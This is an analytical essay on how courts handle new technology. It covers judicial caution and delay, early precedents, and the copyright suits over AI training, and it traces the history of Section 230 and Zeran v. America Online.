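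Justice David Souter agreed, reasoning that television and the Internet might soon reach people through the same device, so a standard for one could have unknown effects on the other. He quoted a warning in *The Path of Cyberlaw* (Lessig, 1995) that a court deciding then what free speech meant in cyberspace would "get it fundamentally wrong", and he cited the medical maxim "First, do no harm." Justice Anthony Kennedy complained that Breyer's opinion "applies no standard". A year later, Breyer and Souter joined the majority in *Reno v. ACLU*, which gave speech on the Internet full First Amendment protection.

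*City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) concerned a police officer in California whose employer had read the text messages on his work pager. Justice Kennedy, writing for the Court, assumed without deciding that employees have a constitutional right to privacy in such messages, and held that the search was reasonable anyway. About eight years after the messages were sent, he wrote that judges risk error if they say too much about an emerging technology "before its role in society has become clear".

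Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but called this attitude indefensible. He argued that courts must apply the Constitution to a new technology when a case requires it, and that opaque opinions leave people without guidance. He wrote that "The-times-they-are-a-changin' is a feeble excuse for disregard of duty." Scalia also predicted that lower courts would treat the majority's passing remarks about privacy as hints about how to rule. If he was right, a court can influence the law on a question it claims to leave open, without giving the reasoning a holding would need.

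The majority opinion in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) was broad despite its cautious language. The state had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media sites that children could join. Kennedy warned that whatever courts said about the Internet "might be obsolete tomorrow". He then compared social media with streets and parks, where American law protects speech most strongly, and struck the statute down. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two others, agreed that the statute was too broad, since it could cover shopping and news sites, but objected to the majority's "undisciplined dicta", meaning remarks unnecessary to the decision.

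In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The justices heard argument on 10 January and ruled a week later, two days before the law took effect. Their unsigned opinion cited Justice Felix Frankfurter's warning, in a 1944 case about taxing airlines, that judges facing new technology should not "embarrass the future". The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied to the law, and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. Although the reasoning was narrow, the ruling allowed the government to shut down a service with some 170 million American users.

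The cases in which justices urged caution had different outcomes. The government won in *Quon* and *TikTok* and lost in *Packingham*, and the result in *Denver Area* was divided. *Reno* and *Riley* show that the Court will sometimes make a general rule for a young technology. The cautious passages are better evidence of how justices explain their decisions than of how narrowly they usually rule.

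### Advice from scholars

Lawrence Lessig, the law professor whom Souter quoted, recommended caution only in some cases. In *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace* (1996), he distinguished questions that judges could answer by "translation" from those they could not. His model for translation was Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). The majority held that police could tap telephones without a warrant because they had not entered anyone's property. Brandeis looked to the purpose of the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. They had protected private life when entering a house was the main way to invade it, so he reasoned that they should also cover a wiretap.

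Where the founders' choices are simple to translate to a new technology, Lessig wanted judges, especially lower-court judges, to be firm. Where those choices give no answer, he accepted that judges might hesitate or defer to elected officials, but he wanted them to "kvetch", meaning to say openly what conflict of values they were leaving unresolved. Breyer and Souter did something like this in *Denver Area*. The opinion in *Quon* did less of it, because it merely assumed the answer.

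Sunstein's advice in the 1990s was more deferential. Devins reports that Sunstein wanted courts to be careful about striking down controls on the Internet while the facts were changing quickly and the consequences were hard to foresee. Devins found this hard to dispute. Under this approach, a mistaken law stays in force while judges learn about the technology.

Dickinson (2026) argues for legislative restraint in *Law Proofing the Future*, published in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate it. He argues that large companies shape the resulting statutes, that lawmakers cannot gather the detailed knowledge they need, and that agencies become too slow to update their rules. In his view, general law on injuries, contracts and crime already covers new technology, and judges can adapt it case by case. Peter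 Huber made a similar proposal for telecommunications in the 1990s. According to *Common Law in Cyberspace* (1999), a review of his book, Huber wanted common law courts to replace the Federal Communications Commission.

This position is compatible with narrow rulings but hard to reconcile with judicial delay. If legislatures hold back because courts will develop the law, courts have to issue decisions that develop it, and a trial ruling followed by a settlement contributes little. Sunstein and Bickel want judges to leave room for legislatures, while Dickinson wants the reverse. If judges and legislatures both follow this advice, neither may answer the question.

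### Courts that cannot choose their cases

Most of the theory of judicial minimalism concerns the Supreme Court, which can choose a case with suitable facts and decline the rest. Trial judges and federal appeals courts mostly have to decide the cases brought to them. *Judicial Minimalism in the Lower Courts* favours narrow rulings in these courts because of this difference, their heavier workloads and the way they assign judges. A judge who did not choose an unusual case should be slow to base a general rule on it. The article also proposes limiting what one judge can do alone, for example by requiring more than one to agree before a court blocks a government policy nationwide.

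The Supreme Court has more reason to rule broadly than lower courts do. It hears argument in well under a hundred cases a term, while the federal appeals courts decide nearly 50,000 a year. If it resolves only the dispute before it, it wastes much of its influence over the many courts it supervises. But the same figures also count against narrow rulings by lower courts. If the Supreme Court will never reach most questions, the lower courts' answers are the only ones people get, and narrow answers may leave the public without a usable rule for decades.

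The article covers only federal courts, and mainly constitutional and administrative law. It leaves out state courts, partly because they vary so much and because elected judges may have a better claim to make policy. But the product question is mostly for state courts to decide. A state trial judge has the same reasons for modesty as a federal one, since she didn't choose the case and her ruling binds nobody else. A state's highest court is more like the US Supreme Court. It usually chooses its civil cases and is the final authority on the state's common law, so the argument that a top court should give guidance applies to it too.

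### How an early precedent goes wrong

The defence of case-by-case lawmaking assumes that judges make better rules with a real dispute in front of them. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that the dispute may distort their judgment. To make a rule, a judge must imagine the cases it will govern. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which they call the availability heuristic. People buying insurance, for example, worry more about hurricanes if one struck last week. The case before a judge comes to mind most easily, so she is likely to think it more typical than it is.

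Two related effects make the mistake harder to avoid. In anchoring, people start from the first example they meet and adjust too little, even when warned about it. In framing, the prominent features of the first case determine which features of later cases seem important. The judge must also decide who wins, and Schauer thinks sympathy for one party can lead her to choose whichever rule produces the right result in the case before her.

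Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, gives an example from *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a suit over an AI image generator. The complaint set a photograph of a football match beside a generated image that had an unnaturally bent leg, two players' arms merged together and a blurred Getty watermark. The watermark mattered mainly to a trademark claim that no other generative AI suit then included, and the picture's ugliness may have been legally irrelevant. A judge could still let the watermark and the ugliness influence a copyright rule that would cover systems whose output looks nothing like this.

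Once a court announces a rule, later judges may extend it by analogy to facts that needed separate analysis. Solow-Niederman feared this would happen with *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, filed in 2020. Ross had used summaries of court decisions to build a legal search engine, and Thomson Reuters sued for copyright infringement. A broad ruling could have governed companies that train chatbots on books, though a search engine and a chatbot do different things. Even companies the ruling didn't cover might have changed their plans because of it.

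Those fears have not come true in the trial courts so far. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross in February 2025 but noted that "only non-generative AI is before me today". That June, two federal judges in California held on the records before them that training language models on books was fair use, meaning copying that copyright law allows without permission. They were free to reason afresh because Bibas had explicitly limited his ruling and because it did not bind them. A published decision from their own appeals court would have constrained them much more.

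A bad rule can also escape review, because parties usually settle when precedent makes the outcome of their dispute fairly clear. The disputes that do reach a court tend to lie at the edges of the rule. According to *Judges as Rulemakers*, Sherwin's reply to Schauer, Schauer also concluded from this that judges may see a rule that works in 99 percent of cases mainly in the other 1 percent, and may change it when they should leave it alone.

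The parties influence which court gives the first answer. Plaintiffs choose where to sue, and defendants can sometimes move the case. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel suit, OpenAI tried to move the case from Georgia state court to federal court. The federal judge ordered it to name every member of a company in its corporate structure to establish the court's jurisdiction. OpenAI withdrew its request, and the suit returned to state court. Solow-Niederman found that well-resourced authors, artists and companies brought many of the early generative AI suits, most of them in the Northern District of California. People with other kinds of injury may have had no part in shaping the first rules.

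Sherwin accepts that judges are prone to these biases but thinks ordinary legal method corrects some of them. A judge who looks for precedents and analogies must read about other disputes, which widens her view beyond the case in front of her. Courts can also treat a new rule as provisional until it has worked in a good number of cases. But this remedy needs earlier decisions, and the first judge to rule on a technology has very few relevant ones.

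Neither side has measured how often cases produce bad rules. Schauer relies mostly on general research into human judgment, and Sherwin says she has no data. Experiments have shown anchoring in judges, but mainly when they set damages, which is a different task from writing a rule. A legislature would not necessarily do better. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out in *The Trouble with Cases* that lawmakers often act after a notorious event, which may be just as unusual as the first lawsuit.

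Schauer and Sherwin agree that courts should decide the first cases narrowly and postpone general rules. But narrow rulings offer only partial protection. Schauer observes that a reason is always more general than the result it supports, so a judge who explains her decision gives later judges reasoning they can extend to other cases. Solow-Niederman would also want more suits, and more varied ones, so that no single case dominates.

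### Undoing a mistaken ruling

In theory, a common law mistake is the easiest kind to correct. The state's highest court can overrule itself, and the legislature can replace the rule by an ordinary majority vote. Courts elsewhere can also decline to follow it, which shows that another rule can work.

Courts can still take generations to correct a mistaken rule. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), English judges refused to let an injured mail-coach driver sue the man who had contracted with the Postmaster General to keep the coach in repair. Later judges in England and America treated the case as a general rule that a careless manufacturer owed nothing to people who had not bought from it directly. New York's highest court made an exception for mislabelled poison in 1852 but did not abandon the rule for ordinary products until *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* in 1916, a case about a collapsed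 car wheel. The House of Lords followed in 1932. Judges could have corrected the rule throughout, but until they did, injured buyers who lost under it went uncompensated.

When the US Supreme Court has misread a statute, it cites Congress's power to amend the statute as a reason to leave the mistake alone. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), it kept a much-criticized 1964 ruling on patent royalties, partly because "Congress can correct any mistake it sees". The Court and Congress can then each wait for the other to act, so a mistake may last longer than their formal powers would suggest. A mistake is easier to correct while it is confined to one appeals court, because a larger bench of that court or the Supreme Court can fix it, as well as Congress.

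Constitutional mistakes are the hardest for anyone outside the Supreme Court to undo. Only a handful of amendments have overturned one of its decisions. The justices know this, so they are somewhat more willing to overrule themselves on constitutional questions.

The direction of a court's mistake also matters, because a legislature can pass a statute to protect people when a court wrongly denies a right, but has no such remedy when a court wrongly creates one. After the Court refused constitutional protection against wiretapping in *Olmstead*, Congress passed a statute in 1934 restricting the interception of calls, which gave people some protection until the Court overruled *Olmstead* in 1967. From 1905 to 1937, in what lawyers call the *Lochner* era, the Court struck down roughly two hundred social and economic laws, by Devins's account, in the name of economic liberty, and legislatures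 could not simply pass them again.

The same asymmetry applies to chatbots. An early Supreme Court mistake in the companies' favour would be much harder to repair than one against them. If the Court wrongly held that chatbot output is not speech, legislatures could still protect it by statute, but they could not take away full constitutional protection if the Court wrongly granted it.

### Ways of not deciding

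Courts have several ways to avoid a question altogether. Each one leaves some law or practice in place.

| Device | What the court does | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Dismisses because the plaintiff has not shown a concrete injury of her own | The challenged law or practice, until someone with a suitable injury sues |
| Ripeness | Dismisses because the dispute has not developed far enough | The law or practice, with the threat of enforcement; the plaintiff may return later |
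| Another ground | Resolves the case without answering the new question | The result for these parties, and any lower-court answers to the open question |
| Remand | Sends the case back for more facts or a different analysis | Whatever the order preserves; a judgment that the higher court vacates loses its force |
| Denial of review | Declines to hear the case | The judgment below, and any precedent it set within that court's territory |

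Courts have already dismissed some AI claims for lack of standing. Solow-Niederman reports that in *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, a suit over an AI tool that writes code, a federal judge dismissed the privacy claims in 2023 because the programmers who sued had not identified any private information at stake. The ruling did not decide whether a company may train a model on private data.

In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), a famous dismissal on grounds close to ripeness, the Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives because the state hardly ever enforced it. The Court struck down the ban in 1965, but only after campaigners had risked conviction by opening a clinic and the state had prosecuted them.

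A court can avoid a question by deciding the case on another ground, as the Supreme Court did in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied part of the code of Java, a programming language, for its phone software. The Court cited rapid technological and business change as a reason not to decide whether copyright covered the code. It assumed that the code was covered and held that Google's copying was fair use. Google won, but the decision left in place an earlier appeals ruling that copyright did cover such code. A court can also avoid a question by sending a case back to a lower court. In 2023 the Supreme Court did this with a suit against Google, without deciding how far Section 230 protected the company.

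A denial of review sets no precedent, and lower courts may not treat it as approval of the ruling it leaves in place. The losing party must still obey that ruling, and an appeals court's published decision remains binding within its circuit.

Trial judges cannot decline a case because its question is too new, and they can seldom dismiss an injury suit for lack of standing, because a person who has been hurt has a concrete injury. They can still decide the case on another ground. If a family sues over a death they blame on a chatbot, a judge might dismiss the claim because the family has not shown that the chatbot caused the death, without deciding whether the chatbot is a product. The next family could still argue that question, but the first would recover nothing.

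## How delay can settle a question without a ruling

When a court leaves a question open, companies still have to decide what to do. If most of them make the same choice, people can come to treat it as a settled rule, although no court or legislature has adopted it. Jamison and Chelle credit case-by-case law with avoiding premature assumptions about how AI will develop. But while judges wait, investors and customers may act on such an assumption, and a court may then find it hard to reject.

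### How a practice becomes a rule

AI developers train their models on huge amounts of text, much of it copyrighted and copied without permission. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, no American court had decided whether fair use covered this kind of copying. A developer that waited for an answer would have fallen years behind its competitors, so going ahead and risking having to pay damages later could be the better choice even for a company that thought it might well lose in court.

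Customers and investors then came to depend on the practice. A business that uses a chatbot to answer its customers has no reason to study the dispute over the training data, but it would suffer if a judge ordered the developer to withdraw the model. By this stage, a ruling against the developer would hurt many people who never chose to take the legal risk.

Settlements and licences then put a price on the practice. A settlement usually ends a suit before any appeals court rules, as happened in Megan Garcia's case, so it leaves no precedent for other companies to cite. But its terms give them an idea of what the practice costs, and they can budget for it.

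By the time a judge has to rule, the statute is the same, but a ruling against the practice would disrupt far more than it would have at the start. If the law allows either answer, the judge has a reason to choose the less disruptive one.

The same process can produce a rule against a practice. If cautious companies buy licences they may not need, judges may come to see paying as normal and copying without payment as wrong. Law professor James Gibson called this "doctrinal feedback" in 2007.

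### The rising cost of a change of course

The earlier example of a higher court choosing between rules A and B, which used invented numbers, can show how this process reduces the value of waiting. One lower court had ruled for A, each lower court had a 30 percent chance of error, and choosing the wrong rule caused a loss of 100. Waiting for up to two more rulings was worth 8.4, before subtracting the losses from delay. Now suppose rule A makes a practice lawful, companies build on it while the court waits, and each round of waiting adds d to the cost of switching to rule B.

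The court switches only if the second and third courts both rule for B, which has a probability of 0.42 × 0.5, or 0.21. Two rounds have passed by then, so switching lowers the payoff by 2d. The expected reduction is 0.21 × 2d, or 0.42d, so the gain from waiting falls to 8.4 − 0.42d.

The switching cost also means the court must be more confident in B before adopting it. Without that cost, the court should adopt B whenever B is more than 50% likely to be correct. Each point of switching cost raises that threshold by half a percentage point.

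| d | Cost of switching after two rounds | Confidence in B needed to switch | Gain from waiting, before its other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 55% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 60% | 4.2 |
| 20 | 40 | 70% | 0 |

Two rulings for B and one for A leave the court exactly 70 percent confident in B. So when d reaches 20, the court gains nothing by switching to B, even if both later courts rule for it. No lower-court ruling in the plan could change the outcome, and the court might as well have adopted A at the start. It could wait for a fourth ruling, but that option is worth only about 1.1 in advance, and the court would probably lose more than that by waiting longer.

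The gain disappears much sooner if the court also counts the ordinary losses from waiting. When each further ruling meant a loss of 5, plus another 2 while the lower courts disagreed, the plan was only just worth following, and it stops being worthwhile once d exceeds about 1.1.

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured d for any AI practice, but it must vary a great deal. A company can add an age check to an app fairly quickly, while removing the influence of millions of books from a finished model may mean retraining it.

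### Reliance and pressure

A judge may properly count only some of this cost. When courts consider overruling a precedent, especially one about property or contracts, they give weight to reliance because people may have arranged their affairs around it. AI developers cannot make that argument about training, because they had no precedent on generative AI to rely on.

A copyright owner who misleads a company into thinking it may copy a work can also lose the right to sue, under a doctrine called equitable estoppel. Delay alone is not enough. In *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), the owner had waited 18 years to sue over the film *Raging Bull*, and the Supreme Court held that she could still seek damages for infringements within the statute's three-year limit.

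Judges have more freedom to consider reliance when they choose a remedy. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that courts also follow in copyright cases, a judge must weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest before ordering an infringer to stop. She can hold that a company broke the law, award damages and still let customers keep using the product. A ruling against a practice therefore doesn't have to destroy everything people have built on it, though the damages might ruin the company.

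Other kinds of pressure have no such legal standing. A judge interpreting a statute is not supposed to favour a company because it has spent a great deal on a practice it knew to be disputed, or because its shares might fall. Parties and their supporters still tell courts how much is at stake. In March 2026, the legal search company Ross told an appeals court that a finding of fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). On 1 September, the U.S. Department of Justice urged the judge in the main suit against OpenAI to treat training as fair use, warning that paid licensing would put American companies at a "competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). The law professor Matthew Sag broadly agrees with the department,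 but points out in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the judge is free to ignore it.

In copyright, it is hard to separate legitimate reliance from mere pressure, because a judge deciding fair use may consider how the copying benefits the public. A chatbot's usefulness to millions of people is relevant to that question, but the developer's spending on data centres is not. Both increase as the industry grows, and a judge who cites the public benefit may also be thinking of the spending.

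### The suits over AI training

In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026), Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend argues that delay has already "loaded the dice" in copyright suits against AI developers. He thinks most of the important legal questions about AI could plausibly go either way, but he expects judges to find it very difficult to hold that training on freely available internet material is unlawful, because so much of the economy now depends on such training. He hopes that developers win on fair use, but he objects to courts waiting so long that they can no longer choose that result freely.

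As evidence, he compares the pace of litigation with the pace of Anthropic's growth. In May 2026 he cited a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies. *New York Times v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2023, had more than 1,300 docket entries (numbered filings and orders) and seemed to him nowhere near a decision. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $4 billion to $9 billion in the second half of 2025 and to nearly $20 billion in the next three months. In the first months of 2026, the *Times* docket went from a request for output logs (entry 1,082) to an argument about an expert's deposition (entry 1,266).

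The number of suits has since grown. ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 100 on 3 April, and its map of the litigation, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), showed 139 on 31 August. The *Times* suit, now part of a multidistrict case before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, has also moved faster than Wilf-Townsend expected. In September the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 amicus briefs, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The joint docket had passed 2,400 entries by then. Stein had not ruled by late November, almost three years after the *Times* sued.

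Courts have ruled on fair use in three other suits. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that training on books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and says authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the sum was too small.

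The settlement compensated authors and publishers but left Alsup's distinction between training and piracy as one trial judge's ruling, which no appeals court will review in that case. Other companies now know what one large claim over pirated books cost, but the settlement did not put a price on training itself. The $1.5 billion also looks smaller as the industry grows. At the rates Wilf-Townsend gives for the second half of 2025, when the parties settled, it equaled between two and four and a half months of Anthropic's revenue. By the end of March 2026, it equaled less than one month's.

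In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also decided in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use in a suit over books by thirteen authors. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) stresses that the authors had offered no evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria suggested that such suits would often succeed with better evidence, because large numbers of AI-generated books could crowd out human authors, a theory known as market dilution. A July 2026 summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras, Contreras (2026), lists a trial scheduled on other issues and no immediate appeal of the fair use ruling.

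Only *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a 2020 suit over a legal search engine, has produced an appeals decision on fair use in AI training. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* recounts that Judge Stephanos Bibas decided in September 2023 that a jury should hear the dispute, then postponed the trial two days before it was due to start. In February 2025 he reversed himself on nearly every issue, and he then certified the main questions for an early appeal. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court affirmed his ruling against Ross. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its material for a very similar purpose.

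Like Bibas, the appeals judges noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only retrieved passages from existing court decisions. Their ruling binds federal trial courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but most of the large suits against chatbot developers are in New York and California. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other parties to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Madigan (2026) gives the rights holders' view of that reach in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

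Earlier in 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about AI and copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture that he said his AI system had made by itself, and a federal appeals court held that the law requires a human author. Wilf-Townsend warns against reading the Supreme Court's refusal as sympathy for artists, because he expects the justices to avoid AI cases for as long as they can. Meanwhile, the Copyright Office rejects works without a human author wherever the applicant lives, so its practice works as a national rule. In this instance, delay preserves a rule that disappoints some users of AI.

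### Whether the rulings favour developers

So far the results fit Wilf-Townsend's prediction. Developers of general-purpose models won both rulings on training itself. The law firm Morrison Foerster expected no final answers in 2026, but in *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026) it saw judges moving towards a consensus that such training is "highly transformative", though they disagreed sharply on other issues. A highly transformative use puts the copied work to a very different purpose, which favours fair use. Developers have lost only where little depended on the result. Alsup penalized piracy, which Anthropic could stop while continuing to train models, and Ross had gone out of business years before its appeal.

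But delay may not have caused these results. Courts had already allowed copying for search engines and plagiarism detectors before generative AI existed, and Sag says the argument for allowing training is essentially the same. Alsup and Chhabria also ruled in mid-2025, before most of the revenue growth that Wilf-Townsend cites. Chhabria even counted the industry's size against it, reasoning that if these products will earn billions or trillions of dollars and really need copyrighted books, the companies will find a way to pay the authors. But he was ruling for Meta, so he risked little by saying this.

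The developers' losses are just as hard to interpret. Bibas's rulings shifted in Thomson Reuters's favor between 2023 and 2025, while the AI industry was growing quickly, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Wilf-Townsend's theory. But this could be because few people would have suffered from a ruling against Ross, or because Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters, which made the legal case against it unusually strong.

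Stein's decision will be a better test. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works. At the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per infringed work, damages would total $8.1 billion if every work qualified. A ruling against OpenAI on training would show that a judge can still upset a practice a large industry relies on. A ruling for OpenAI would be harder to interpret, because Stein might reach it on the law alone.

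Stein could also rule separately on training and on ChatGPT's use of web pages in its answers. The Wikimedia Foundation told him that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. OpenAI could change how ChatGPT uses web pages without retraining its models. In the terms of the earlier example, d is low for that practice and high for training, so the years of delay should matter much less to a ruling on ChatGPT's use of web pages.

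Delay has also given the publishers new evidence. Fair use depends partly on how the copying affects the market for the work, which can include the market for licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents rights holders, told Stein that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist and that harm to them counts. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that licences bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, do not establish a broader market. He also considers licensing impossible at internet scale. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the appeals court above Stein ruled against a company whose researcher had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had set up a workable way to sell licences for copying.

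Every licence a developer signs before the ruling may therefore help the publishers argue that developers can and should pay. By August 2026, one of three record companies had settled with the AI music company Suno, and two of three had settled with its competitor Uncharted Labs. The settlements came with licensing deals, which a later judge could take as signs of a working market. Delay can thus strengthen the legal case for a ruling against developers as well as make such a ruling more disruptive. Wilf-Townsend discusses only the disruption.

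### Earlier technologies that spread during a lawsuit

Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder in 1976, when few Americans owned one. Sony won at trial in 1979 and lost on appeal in 1981. By January 1984, when the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony, millions of homes had a recorder. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had shown no sign of forbidding "the millions of people who watch television every day" to record programs to watch later.

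The majority's stated reasons concerned how people used the machine, not Sony's investment in it. Most owners recorded programs to watch later, many copyright holders did not object, and the studios had not proved harm. But the surveys of owners dated from 1978, and the courts received hardly any new evidence about use after 1979. Further delay therefore taught the justices little, while the number of people whom a ruling could upset grew enormously over the last five years of the suit.

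Public reliance on recorders may still have helped the Court reach the better answer. People bought recorders because they found them useful, and the studios later earned large sums from selling and renting films on tape. A ruling for Universal in 1976 would have come before anyone could observe either benefit. Some of the industry's growth is evidence of what the public would lose from such a ruling, though Wilf-Townsend treats that growth as a distortion.

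*Google v. Oracle* shows how a court can use legal doctrine to account for reliance. Oracle sued in 2010, and by the time the Supreme Court ruled, Google's Android phone software was running on more than 2.5 billion devices, according to Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent. Justice Breyer's majority opinion gave weight to the effort programmers had put into learning Java, rather than treating Android as too big to disturb. He reasoned that Oracle could harm the public by controlling how they used that skill. These outside programmers had not copied Oracle's code for Android, so their reliance deserved more weight than Google's own spending. Thomas thought Google's success counted against it, because the copying had helped it earn tens of billions of dollars at Oracle's expense.

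Courts sometimes rule against a practice even after it has become popular or long established. Federal judges ordered Napster, a service for sharing music files, to stop infringing in 2001, when it had tens of millions of users. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring DNA was not patentable, despite decades of patents on human genes. Napster is the weaker example because the suit against it was quick, so people had little time to come to rely on the service.

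### Who can afford the wait

Delay can also discourage people from using AI. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of companies that might deploy it in health care but cannot tell how courts would divide liability if an AI tool contributed to a patient's injury. These companies may sensibly avoid the tool in some settings. The de facto rule is then that nobody uses it, and patients who might have benefited are unlikely to know or sue. Courts also learn less, because a tool that hospitals never adopt produces no injuries, evidence or cases. An early ruling or statute on who is liable might help, but waiting for more suits would not.

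The effect of delay also depends on the parties' finances. A well-funded company can establish its practice as normal during a long suit, while a small one may close before a judge reaches the question. Ross closed its service in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued, and said it could not continue because of the cost of the lawsuit. The final answer on its training data was still more than five years away. OpenAI faced a far larger set of claims and kept growing.

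The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, agrees in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* that precedents often arrive after the technology has moved on, but it opposes relying on lawsuits to make the rules. It argues that small developers will settle even weak claims to avoid years of expensive disputes over documents and experts, while the largest companies can afford to fight. It prefers industry standards and disclosure rules that courts enforce in particular disputes.

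This criticism also applies to proposals for faster suits. A shorter timetable could reduce the total cost of a case, but it would force a small company to pay for lawyers and experts within months. If more defendants settled as a result, courts would issue fewer rulings, and settlements would set the price of the practice sooner. A faster schedule helps prevent a de facto rule only if the parties keep litigating long enough for a judge to decide the disputed question.

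## Internet liability and online speech, 1991 to 2026

In 1997, American courts gave early and broad answers to two large questions about the internet. In June, the Supreme Court held in *Reno v. ACLU* that the Constitution protects speech online as fully as speech in print. In November, a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that an online service is not liable for what its users post, even after someone complains. The Supreme Court had 410 findings of fact about how the internet worked, while the appeals court had little more than the plaintiff's complaint and AOL's answer to it. Neither result changed much until more than 25 years later.

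### Two libel suits and a statute

Libel law has long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that prints a false and damaging statement is liable much as the statement's author is, while a bookshop that sells a libelous book is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the libel.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial judge in New York treated CompuServe, an online service, like a bookshop. CompuServe carried a newsletter that an outside firm wrote and uploaded, and it had no chance to read each issue first. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge reached the opposite result after an anonymous user of Prodigy's finance board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, used software to screen for offensive words, and had board leaders who could delete posts. The judge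 accepted *Cubby* but held that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by choosing to edit.

After these rulings, a service that ignored its users' posts was safer from liability than one that moderated them. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), describes Congress's concern about this "perverse incentive". Neither ruling bound any other court, and Congress acted before any appeals court had reviewed them. The House adopted a remedy on 4 August 1995, ten weeks after the Prodigy decision, and it became law the following February as Section 230. Under its main clause, nobody may treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

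Supporters of early rulings hope for roughly what happened here. A trial judge gave a clear answer, and lawmakers who disliked it replaced it before other courts could adopt it. But they wrote "publisher" without mentioning distributors, so judges had to decide whether a service could still be liable, as a bookshop can be, once it knew about a libel.

### *Zeran*

In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the post. He received death threats, and within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first post after he complained, but more appeared. Zeran sued, arguing that AOL had acted too slowly once it knew about the posts and should be held to a distributor's duty, the standard applied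 in *Cubby*.

Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, writing for the Fourth Circuit, rejected this argument. He reasoned that distributor liability is only one kind of publisher liability, because libel law treats anyone who passes on a statement as having published it, and that a service that receives a complaint must make a publisher's decision about whether to keep or withdraw the post.

His other reason was that if a complaint were enough to make a service liable, a service with millions of users would have to investigate a great many complaints quickly. Removing a post takes less work than investigating it, so the service would tend to delete lawful speech whenever anyone objected. It might also stop looking for bad posts, since finding one would give it the knowledge that made it liable. Wilkinson concluded that either response would defeat the statute's purpose.

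The court had no evidence to test that forecast, because AOL had won on the pleadings, before either side could show how many complaints AOL received or what it cost to check one. Wilkinson took his figure for the size of the online services from *Reno*. His argument about the word "publisher" is also disputable, since Congress legislated after a well-known case had distinguished publishers from distributors. Still, his reading of the ambiguous clause was reasonable, and it was the first by a federal appeals court.

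### Why the other courts agreed

The Supreme Court declined to review *Zeran* in 1998. The Tenth Circuit followed *Zeran* in 2000, the Third in 2003 and the First in 2007. The highest state courts of Florida, California and New York also followed it, Florida's by a 4–3 vote. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit suggested in 2003 that the clause might be only a definition, but he decided the case on another ground.

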